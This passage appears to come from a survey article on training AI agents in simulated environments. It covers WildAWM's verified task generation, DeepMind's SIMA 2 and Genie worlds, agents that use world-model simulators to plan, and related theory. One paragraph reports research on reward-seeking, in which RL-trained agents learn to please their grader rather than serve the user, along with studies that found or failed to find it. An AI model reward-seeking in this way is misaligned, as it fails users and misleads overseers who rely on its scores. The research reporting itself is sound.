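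Each of the 341 tasks requires the agent to use a graphical website, a command line and MCP services. In one task, a technician needs surge protectors for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent confirms in a chat thread that the client has approved the order, then writes a script to compare the stock list, the parts list and a specification sheet. Two products in the online shop have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs to find the white one with a digital display. It adds this one to the cart, writes a note and messages a colleague.

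Before accepting a task, WildAWM has agents attempt it six times, three of them with a hint. The agents combine three open models with six different agent programs. The task must then pass five checks:

- At least one attempt succeeds, using all three interfaces.
- At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails, so the task isn't too easy.
- The verifier reports failure on an untouched computer.
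- The verifier, a language model reading the transcript and an agent inspecting the computer agree about all six attempts.
- The inspecting agent keeps to its verdict when told that the opposite is true.

The last check guards against a judge that accepts whatever claim it is given. Tasks that fail a check go back to GLM-5.2 for revision, and about 53% of candidates eventually pass. In this process, GLM-5.2 reads an average of 70 million tokens to produce one task, about as many as in 17 attempts at solving it.

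On 100 sampled rollouts, the finished verifiers agreed with the majority verdict of several stronger judges 95% of the time. Those judges were also language models, so the test could miss errors that they all share. Unlike AWM, WildAWM trains with the verifier's code alone. As in *ExecVerify*, a failed attempt still gets partial credit. WildAWM multiplies the fraction of checks passed by 0.1, so an attempt that passes three of four gets a reward of 0.075, compared with 1 for passing all four.

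### Gains on web, office and desktop tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 100 of GLM-5.2's recorded solutions, then trained them with RL on 208 other tasks. Both improved on all eight outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 4B, before | 4B, after | 35B, before | 35B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 26.4 | 45.7 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | 30.1 | 39.8 | 53.5 | 67.3 |
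| QwenClawBench (personal and office tasks) | 44.1 | 48.4 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| Claw-Eval (personal and office tasks) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 54.7 |
| CUA-Gym (desktop and web applications) | 21.4 | 37.4 | 53.7 | 66.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop software) | 18.2 | 22.5 | 33.2 | 49.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer desktop tasks) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 7.0 | 9.0 | 23.6 | 26.3 |
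| Average | 21.8 | 30.0 | 42.8 | 53.4 |

Training on only 308 tasks produced these broad gains. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a related project built on existing desktop applications, argues that artificial web pages leave a sim-to-real gap on actual software. Gains of 11 points on live websites and 16 on desktop software suggest that the gap is manageable, at least for the larger model.

About half of the larger model's improvement depended on GLM-5.2's demonstrations. RL without them raised the average to 48.1, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 10.6 with them. The demonstrations also taught the agent to combine interfaces. The share of consecutive tool calls that switched interfaces rose from 18.4% to 24.7% after fine-tuning, but fell to 15.7% after RL alone.

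RL contributed more on long tasks. On three of the benchmarks, the model trained only to imitate GLM-5.2 solved about 45% of tasks within 120 steps, compared with 47% for RL alone and 54% for both together. But no version of the training clearly helped on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks, which were also difficult for GLM-5.2. As with Qwen-AgentWorld, much of what the agent learned may have come from a stronger model.

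The tasks can still be difficult for models stronger than the one that wrote them. GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60% of the held-out test tasks, and it failed 27% of them in all eight attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks could help train frontier models, but they trained only the two Qwen models.

### How much the number of environments matters

AWM provides the most direct evidence on how the number of environments affects training. The team trained its 4B model on 10, 100 and 526 environments, and didn't have the computing power to train on all 1,000. Training on 10 made the model much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Three results from one small model don't show how quickly the returns diminish.

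More environments help only if their rewards are sound. In an experiment with WildAWM, the team removed one check at a time, generated new tasks and fine-tuned the 4B model on the resulting demonstrations. With all five checks, the model's average score on three outside benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 35.3. When the judges were not required to agree, it scored 28.8, slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

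Training in more varied environments may also encourage reward-seeking, in which an agent works out what its grader will accept and aims for that instead of what the user wanted. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Learning how one shop handles cancelled orders helps only in similar shops, and the agent spends less time in each as their number grows, whereas learning to please the grader can help everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, proposed a similar hypothesis. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run sided more with the grader. However, vigji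 (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models before and after more RL, so neither tested whether a greater variety of environments makes reward-seeking more likely.

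## Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 and learning from play in game worlds

Commercial video games are also environments written as programs, usually with far richer worlds than AWM's simulated shops. They offer no tools for an agent to call, so Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent, announced in November 2025, plays as a person would, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Games also rarely have a built-in check for whether a player has done what someone asked.

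SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as "climb the ladder", but could not reason or reply in words. DeepMind based SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller, faster Gemini model that processes both images and text. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

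### Learning from recorded play

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training a model in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the data is recordings of people playing. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The team cut the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each, then fine-tuned the model to write the matching key presses and mouse movements as text.

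A recording shows what a player did but not why, so the larger Gemini Pro added reasoning and conversation that matched the gameplay to a small set of good recordings. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks, each with a saved game state, an instruction and a check for success.

### Success in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of the test tasks in games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players who already knew the games, according to DeepMind's figures in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). Time limits may partly explain why the gap between SIMA 2 and the human players was narrow, since some tasks allowed only three seconds, and the players did better when the SIMA team lifted the limits.

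Most of SIMA 2's skill came from training on play. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the same ten environments, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task at least once, while SIMA 1 managed two. Each kind of task had 15 different starting worlds, and SIMA 2 may have failed in many of them, so its overall success rate may be well below 52%. ASKA is the better test of generalisation because it only came out in June 2024, whereas Gemini was probably trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft.

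For comparison, the team recruited people who had never played either game. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a newcomer. But a person learns the basics of a game within two or three tasks, while SIMA 2's memory covers only a short stretch of play, and it needs further training to improve.

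### Practice with a task setter and a judge

That further training doesn't need new human recordings. A Gemini model proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably achieve, based on the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on whether SIMA 2 completes the task and avoids unnecessary actions. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The model that sets the tasks can also use the scores to assign more practice in weak skills.

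The SIMA team first ran the loop in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks, without the task setter. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and all of them after several rounds, when its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. This is weak evidence that it played better than they did, because the comparison used scores from the same judge that had been used to train SIMA 2. The deduction for unnecessary actions may also have lowered the scores of people who finished a task but took a detour.

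The full loop, with the task setter, produced more convincing evidence. After the agent had practiced this way, researchers gave it instructions for working through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game itself determines whether a player can build a shelter, so the agent could not have succeeded just by earning high scores from the judge.

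Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes this as learning "without additional human-generated data". That is accurate in that the agent was not trained on human demonstrations of ASKA, but it started from skills learned from human play, and the team had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched people's preferences.

### Testing and training in Genie 3's generated worlds

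The loop still needs a game to run in, even with automatic tasks and scores. Genie 3, DeepMind's video world model, can generate one from a written description at 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that the model is not given the agent's goal and simulates only the results of its actions. DreamGym's text simulator, by contrast, was given the task and could adjust its replies to it.

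The SIMA team first tested SIMA 2 in Genie 3 without training it there. Although the agent had learned only in games and research environments, it found its way to requested places in photorealistic streets and landscapes. The team gives examples of this but does not report a success rate.

In a separate experiment, SIMA 2 trained in Genie 3. The team ran the practice loop in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, then tested the agent in natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. SIMA 2 had not practised in the natural scenes, so some of what it learned in the urban scenes must have carried over.

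The agent both practiced and was tested in Genie 3, so the experiment shows transfer from one generated world to another. It does not show that such practice makes an agent better in an ordinary game or helps a robot. The tasks were mostly navigation, and the experiment did not include a comparison with an equal amount of practice in a conventional game.

Genie 3's short memory limits what an agent could practise in these worlds. TechRepublic reports that the model can keep a simulation going for several minutes but retains only about the last minute. If an agent leaves a house and returns three minutes later, the house may look different. An agent could therefore practise walking to a mushroom, but not a project like the ASKA shelter, which took up to an hour.

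### Genie 4 and newer game-playing agents

DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulator with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. At launch, DeepMind gave access only to selected testers.

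Even the demonstration videos contain errors. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some that viewers noticed, including a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who acquires a helmet although the prompt specified none. A conventional game engine stores whether a door is locked, much as AWM's database stores a cancelled order, whereas Genie 4 has to generate the door again when the player returns. One demonstration shows a humanoid robot playing checkers, but Popular AI points out that this does not establish that a robot trained in such a world would perform as well outside it.

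DeepMind has not announced a successor to SIMA 2. Moufarek and Bolton (August 2026) still presented it as DeepMind's general game-playing agent in *From Atari to EVE Online*. They plan to start new research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game that rewards plans lasting weeks or months. The research would test long-term memory and planning, two of SIMA 2's main weaknesses.

General-purpose models have also made progress on long games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents given the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. DeepMind had not built the model for Minecraft, so an agent can apparently carry out a very long plan in a game without being specially trained to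 play. But these agents controlled their characters through a programming library, so they didn't need the fine keyboard and mouse control that SIMA 2 had to learn.

The choice of interface can greatly change the results. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the game as a grid of text characters, 3.7% when it saw images, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Each score averages only five episodes, but the differences suggest that the very low scores of untrained Gemini models in SIMA 2's games may partly reflect difficulty with the screen and controls.

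### Whether play improves reasoning outside games

SIMA 2's training made Gemini worse at other things. The table shows how its scores changed relative to those of the same Gemini model without the game training:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

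If the original model solved 60% of the mathematics problems, for example, the final agent would solve about 51%. The SIMA team calls this "only a minor regression", but losing 15% to 20% of a score in mathematics and science is more than minor. The agent still kept most of its abilities, probably in part because the team mixed Gemini's ordinary pretraining data with the game recordings. RL recovered some of the loss in mathematics but doubled the loss in code.

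Most of SIMA 2's data was for imitation, and the damage may come more from that than from games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a vision-language model on two simple games, Snake and one about rotating 3D objects, and then tested it on mathematics. RL on the games improved performance by 12.3% overall, while supervised fine-tuning on game data lowered it by 1.9%. Fine-tuning on Snake alone reduced scores by 9.7% in mathematical reasoning and 12.7% in geometry. In the RWML experiments, too, fine-tuning harmed a model's general knowledge more than RL did.

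The two games also helped with different kinds of mathematics, Snake with expressions and coordinates, and the rotation game with angles and lengths. This difference makes it more plausible that the model learned something from the games themselves, since a general benefit of RL would not depend so clearly on which game it played.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared games more directly with other kinds of training. They used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 games and puzzles drawn as grids of text characters. Training lasted 100 updates of 1,024 rollouts each. They then tested the model on problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, alongside the original model and versions trained with RL on mathematics or code. The game-trained model did best, with 63.48% correct.

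The versions trained on mathematics and code also went through RL, so RL alone can't explain the advantage. However, the test favours training on games, because Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and small games, which resemble the training tasks more than a mathematics competition or a software repository does. The result therefore does not show that games teach mathematics better than mathematics problems do. No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison, which dates from September 2026.

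Experiments that test mathematics directly have produced very different results. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) used RL to train a model on seven logic puzzles, one at a time. Before this training, the model averaged 44.51% on mathematics benchmarks. Nonograms, in which the player fills in a grid from numerical clues, raised the average most, to 46.82%. Five other puzzles added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, while Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, lowered the average to 43.95%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

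The gain was much larger in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on constraint puzzles with supervised fine-tuning and RL, with no mathematics in either stage. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Producing more varied attempts can raise this score, so the result doesn't show that the reliability of a single answer improved by the same amount. The 20-point gain also includes the effect of the fine-tuning.

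What a model learns from a game may depend on what is rewarded. *Stratagem* (2026) discusses SPIRAL, an earlier method that improved a model's reasoning by having it play text games against itself. SPIRAL rewards only winning, which can teach rules such as "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere. Stratagem multiplies each rollout's advantage by a rating of how well its reasoning would transfer to other problems, so a win through a game-specific trick influences training less than a win through general reasoning. It also adds a reward for reasoning that develops over the course of the game.

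## Agents that consult a simulator before acting, and whether they plan better

An agent that practises in a game or simulator can score higher without planning any better. It may have learned the controls, stopped repeating itself or memorised which command usually works, so evidence of planning has to come from the agent's choices rather than its score.

If an agent compares predicted outcomes, changing a prediction should sometimes change its choice, and accurate predictions should lead to better choices than wrong ones. The agent should also outperform one that uses the same amount of computation for ordinary reasoning. Few of the training experiments test for these effects, although the Qwen team checked whether the predictions in an agent's reasoning came true, and the SPA experiments in Sokoban compared agents that wrote predictions with agents that didn't. A separate simulator makes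 planning easier to study because researchers can see the agent's query, the simulator's answer and the agent's next action.

### Search over predicted outcomes

Hao and colleagues introduced RAP in 2023. It uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Imagine-then-Plan*, 2026). It explores the predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that repeatedly extends the most promising branches of a tree of possible moves. WebDreamer, introduced in 2024, simulates the results of possible actions on websites before choosing one.

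Suppose a user asks an agent to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday without paying a fee. The agent drafts two actions, and the simulator predicts the result of each three times. A scorer rates each prediction from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for being on the right track:

| Candidate action | Predicted results | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Change dates" | Free date change (twice), $15 fee (once) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 |
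| Click "Cancel and rebook" | Cancellation fee (twice), free cancellation (once) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |

The agent clicks "Change dates". If this hotel actually charges for date changes but not for cancellations, the agent has chosen the wrong button because of the comparison. Running more simulations would not help, because the simulator would repeat the same error.

The number of predictions grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With two candidates at every step, a full search needs 2 predictions to look one step ahead, 14 for three steps and 62 for five. Another option, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* treats separately, is to use the simulator as a verifier that screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed. Word2World's check before a purchase worked this way. Such a check can prevent a mistake with a single prediction, but the agent doesn't compare alternatives.

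### An exact copy of the environment as an optional tool

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use a simulator that makes no mistakes. They gave nine vision-language models four tasks: FrozenLake, Sokoban, walking to a target in a 3D scene, and moving objects with a robot arm. When an agent asked what an action would do, the software copied the environment, ran the action in the copy and returned up to three images. Inaccurate simulation therefore can't explain the agents' failures, although they still had to interpret the images correctly.

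Each model worked under three conditions. It either didn't know about the simulator, could choose on each turn whether to simulate or act, or had instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table shows average success rates, along with how often the agents used the simulator when it was optional:

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
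| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama-4 Maverick, which consulted the simulator in almost every episode, lost 8 points. Requiring the models to use the simulator lowered every model's average.

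Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but fell by 3 points on navigation. The published rates imply 64 episodes for each puzzle, so GPT-5 solved about eight more episodes of FrozenLake and five more of Sokoban. It consulted the simulator in only 13 of its FrozenLake episodes. Its share of valid moves on FrozenLake also rose from 35% to 52%, so the longer instructions, which included demonstrations, may have helped it write commands correctly.

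Requiring agents to simulate probably makes simulation look worse than it is. Each episode had a limit of 15 turns, and the paper's pseudocode counts a simulated action as a turn. On navigation, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.5 turns when it had to simulate and spent 12.2 of them on simulation, which left hardly any for walking. Its success rate fell from 66% to 21%. Qian and colleagues conclude that episode length was not a main cause of the differences, but these figures suggest that it mattered when simulation was required. The limit may also explain some of the losses when simulation was optional. A fairer test would count only real actions toward the limit.

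The abstract's finding that some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases comes from a different part of the study, in which models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator, Wan2.1, to show what might happen. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. No model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. Ignoring the generator may have been sensible, since its output was sometimes confusing.

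To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand, then had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched theirs in 82% of the 60 cases. According to the abstract, agents misused about 15% of predictions. The researchers concluded that agents were bad at deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. In the interactive tasks, the agents often planned again after every prediction without making progress. In the picture questions, vague requests produced ambiguous images.

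Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, which RAP and WebDreamer do as part of their search. Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulator calls failed more often, although agents may have made more calls because the tasks were harder.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, so the results may not apply to the much stronger agents of late 2026. The April 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* still described knowing when to simulate and how to use the result as the central open problem for tool-using agents. It also cites a more favourable result from MCP-Cosmos, where agents that simulated their tool calls before making them succeeded more often and chose more accurate parameters.

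### WorldEvolver and the limits of better predictions

WorldEvolver makes some of these decisions for the agent. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent drafts an action and the same language model predicts the result. The agent sees the prediction only if the model was confident enough in it, then keeps or changes its draft.

The model's weights stay fixed, but its predictions improve as it collects notes. WorldEvolver stores the real result of each action and retrieves past examples with similar wording. When a prediction is wrong, a language model compares it with the real observation and writes a rule to prevent the mistake from recurring. WorldEvolver measures confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the predicted tokens:

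confidence = exp[(1 / number of tokens) × Σ log p(token)]

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is the cube root of their product, 0.324, or about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would not see this prediction.

The WorldEvolver team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. It used two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and ReflAct, which also makes the agent reflect on its current state and goal. A task counted as solved if any of five tries succeeded:

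| Simulator | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.25% | 50.00% | 65.56% | 60.00% |
| RAWM-φ (fixed library of past results) | 41.79% | 42.54% | 57.78% | 58.89% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, untrained version | 38.81% | 30.60% | 60.00% | 58.89% |
| WorldEvolver without the confidence filter | 43.28% | 44.78% | 62.22% | 62.22% |
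| WorldEvolver | 50.75% | 47.01% | 63.33% | 63.33% |

On ALFWorld, the ReAct agent solved 68 tasks with WorldEvolver, 66 without a simulator, and 52 and 56 with weaker simulators. WorldEvolver beat the agent without a simulator in only two of the four results columns, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Its filter raised success by 7.5 points in the first column, which accounts for the whole advantage there, and may have helped mainly by hiding harmful predictions.

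A smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, improved by 1.5 to 7.8 points across all four settings. WorldEvolver suggests that GPT-5.4-mini had less to gain because it could already work out the effects of many actions.

Prediction accuracy also had little effect on task success. When the team erased Gemma's notes before each recorded ScienceWorld rollout, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In the planning test, erasing the notes before each task lowered success by about a point. The planning agent could keep its notes across its five tries at a task, and it could recover from a bad prediction once it saw the real result.

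Another experiment directly tested whether predictions affect the agent's choices. The team gave Gemma no predictions, noisy ones or perfect ones, and compared its actions with those of a stronger teacher. Perfect predictions increased agreement with the teacher and noisy ones reduced it. This shows that the agent used the predictions, but matching a teacher's next action more often doesn't necessarily mean completing more tasks. Unlike Qian and colleagues' agents, Gemma also didn't have to choose when to request a prediction.

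### Training agents to look ahead

Imagine-then-Plan trains an agent to decide how far to look ahead. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8B Qwen model on expert demonstrations and the agent's own rollouts to simulate the environment. Before each real action, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, possibly zero. The agent and the simulator produce those steps together, and the agent reads the result before acting.

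Because the demonstrations don't show how far ahead the experts looked, the team calculates a suitable number of steps, k:

best k = the value that maximises log p(expert's action | state, k imagined steps) − λ × k

For example, with λ = 0.1, an agent might give the expert's action a probability of 0.30 without lookahead, 0.50 after one imagined step and 0.52 after two. The scores are then −1.20, −0.79 and −0.85, so the agent learns to imagine one step. However, these imagined steps follow the expert's actions, so they may reveal the action the agent should be working out. A later RL stage avoids this by having the agent imagine its own actions. This stage rewards success and deducts a small amount for each imagined step.

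With an 8B Qwen model as the agent, the success rates were:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no training | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| RAP, no agent training | 28.6% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, no agent training | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| Imitation | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Prediction and imitation, as in Early Experience | 82.1% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
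| Imagine-then-Plan with RL | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% |

Without the RL stage, the trained agent reached only 71.4% on ALFWorld, barely more than imitation, so access to predictions did little by itself. RL may have taught the agent to use the simulator, or simply to play ALFWorld. GRPO without a simulator had already brought 7B agents to 81.0% in the RWML experiments and 90.5% in Yu and colleagues' test of ECHO. Liu and colleagues' main comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include an agent trained with the same RL but no simulator.

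The experiments on lookahead depth provide better evidence of planning. Success peaked at three imagined steps and then declined, while predictions became less accurate with each step. Letting the agent choose the depth worked better than choosing it at random and used less computation. The agent therefore seems to benefit from looking further ahead in some situations than in others.

The untrained version did much worse in the WorldEvolver experiments, performing below the agent without a simulator in seven of eight settings. With Gemma-4-26B, the simulator predicted only 1.5% of ALFWorld observations exactly. It had no special training, so these experiments did not test Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator.

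*Internalizing the Future* trains the agent to write its own forecasts instead of using a separate simulator. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning and RL on examples of forecasts taught a 2B model the format, but its forecasts often had little to do with what happened next, although they looked reasonable.

They therefore introduced forecasts earlier, during mid-training on 200 billion tokens of agent rollouts. At random points in these recordings, they inserted a summary of what happened later and another language model's estimate of the chance of success. Fine-tuning then taught the agent to write such forecasts before acting. During RL, the agent earned rewards for forecasts that came true and for realistic confidence:

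confidence reward = outcome − (stated probability of success − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that states 80% confidence scores 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. One that states 30% and fails scores −0.09.

The average scores on seven sets of search questions were:

| Mid-training | Fine-tuning and RL | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | No forecasts | 46.1 |
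| Ordinary rollouts | Forecasts, ordinary RL | 47.0 |
| Rollouts with forecasts | No forecasts | 45.2 |
| Rollouts with forecasts | Forecasts, ordinary RL | 49.1 |
| Rollouts with forecasts | Forecasts, RL that rewards their accuracy | 50.6 |

The new mid-training helped only when the agent also wrote forecasts before acting. This suggests that the forecasts were useful, and that the agent had not just absorbed more facts from the altered data. But writing them also gave the agent more text in which to reason. On problems from three AIME mathematics competitions, average accuracy rose from 28.0% with ordinary training to only 29.5% with the full method.

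The agent writes a forecast for one plan and does not have to consider others. It may get better at judging whether that plan will work, yet still not compare it with alternatives. Qian and colleagues found the same weakness in agents with an external simulator.

### Writing a policy from the environment's source code

A coding agent can also plan in advance if it has access to the program that runs the environment. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026), OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6 Astra, reads an environment's source code and writes a program that chooses actions. Codex can test and revise this program. The finished program runs without calling a language model.

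The tests included StarCraft battles, small grid worlds and physical control tasks. The resulting programs matched or beat conventional RL with far less experience of the environment, and in some tasks Codex needed no trial and error. Codex did better when it could see the source code than when it couldn't. This comparison keeps the agent the same and changes what it knows about the environment, so it is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can turn an accurate world model into good decisions.

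The paper argues that a model doesn't need RL on each new task, but it does not show that developers could build a model like GPT-6 Astra without RL. The benchmarks are also well known, so GPT-6 Astra may already have encountered useful strategies for them. The method requires the environment's source code, which is available for environments like those in AWM but rarely for commercial websites.

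### What competence implies about world models

A mathematical result is sometimes taken as a reason to train agents on prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone with access to a sufficiently general agent's policy can recover a model of its environment from its choices. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
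- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions available and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most:

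√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error falls from about 0.23 when n is 10 to 0.07 when n is 100. An agent that can reliably achieve longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent can press a left button and aim for the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a right button and aim for more than k. When k is 6, the left-hand goal has a 35% chance of success, so a perfect agent presses the right button. When k is 7, that chance rises to 62%, and the agent switches to the left button. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can estimate that the door opens 7 times out of 10 without seeing the door.

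Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a world model. But the agent could learn that model through ordinary RL on many different goals, without ever training on prediction. The theorem also does not imply that training an agent to predict its environment will make it competent. Qian and colleagues gave agents access to an exact copy of the environment, and the agents usually did no better. The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it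 does not show that the agent uses that model to plan.

Current language agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. Microsoft's 14B terminal agent, for example, became much more successful after GRPO training but barely improved at predicting terminal output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent was far from being competent at every possible goal. Many real actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, are also irreversible, so an agent can't always return to an earlier state.

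*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they see only in part, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals must still refer to the environment's true state, including the parts the agent can't see. If they refer only to observations, an agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing how the hidden environment works.

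## What the results imply for the pace of AI progress

Few of these experiments show that world models help agents plan better. AI progress could still speed up if simulated environments let developers train agents on far more experience, whether or not the agents use a simulator to plan.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by the RL pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the starting point of this case. They argue that models have nearly exhausted what human data can teach them in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that agents will have to learn mostly from their own interactions. Adding simulators to their argument gives five premises:

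1. The supply of useful human text is limited.
2. An agent can always generate more experience.
3. Agents lack environments to practise in.
4. Models can now write or simulate those environments.
5. A better model makes a better simulator, which trains a still better model.

If the first four hold, simulated practice can make models better. Only the last implies that progress will keep speeding up.

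### Whether text is running out and experience is not

Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before any RL. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, despite being almost three years newer.

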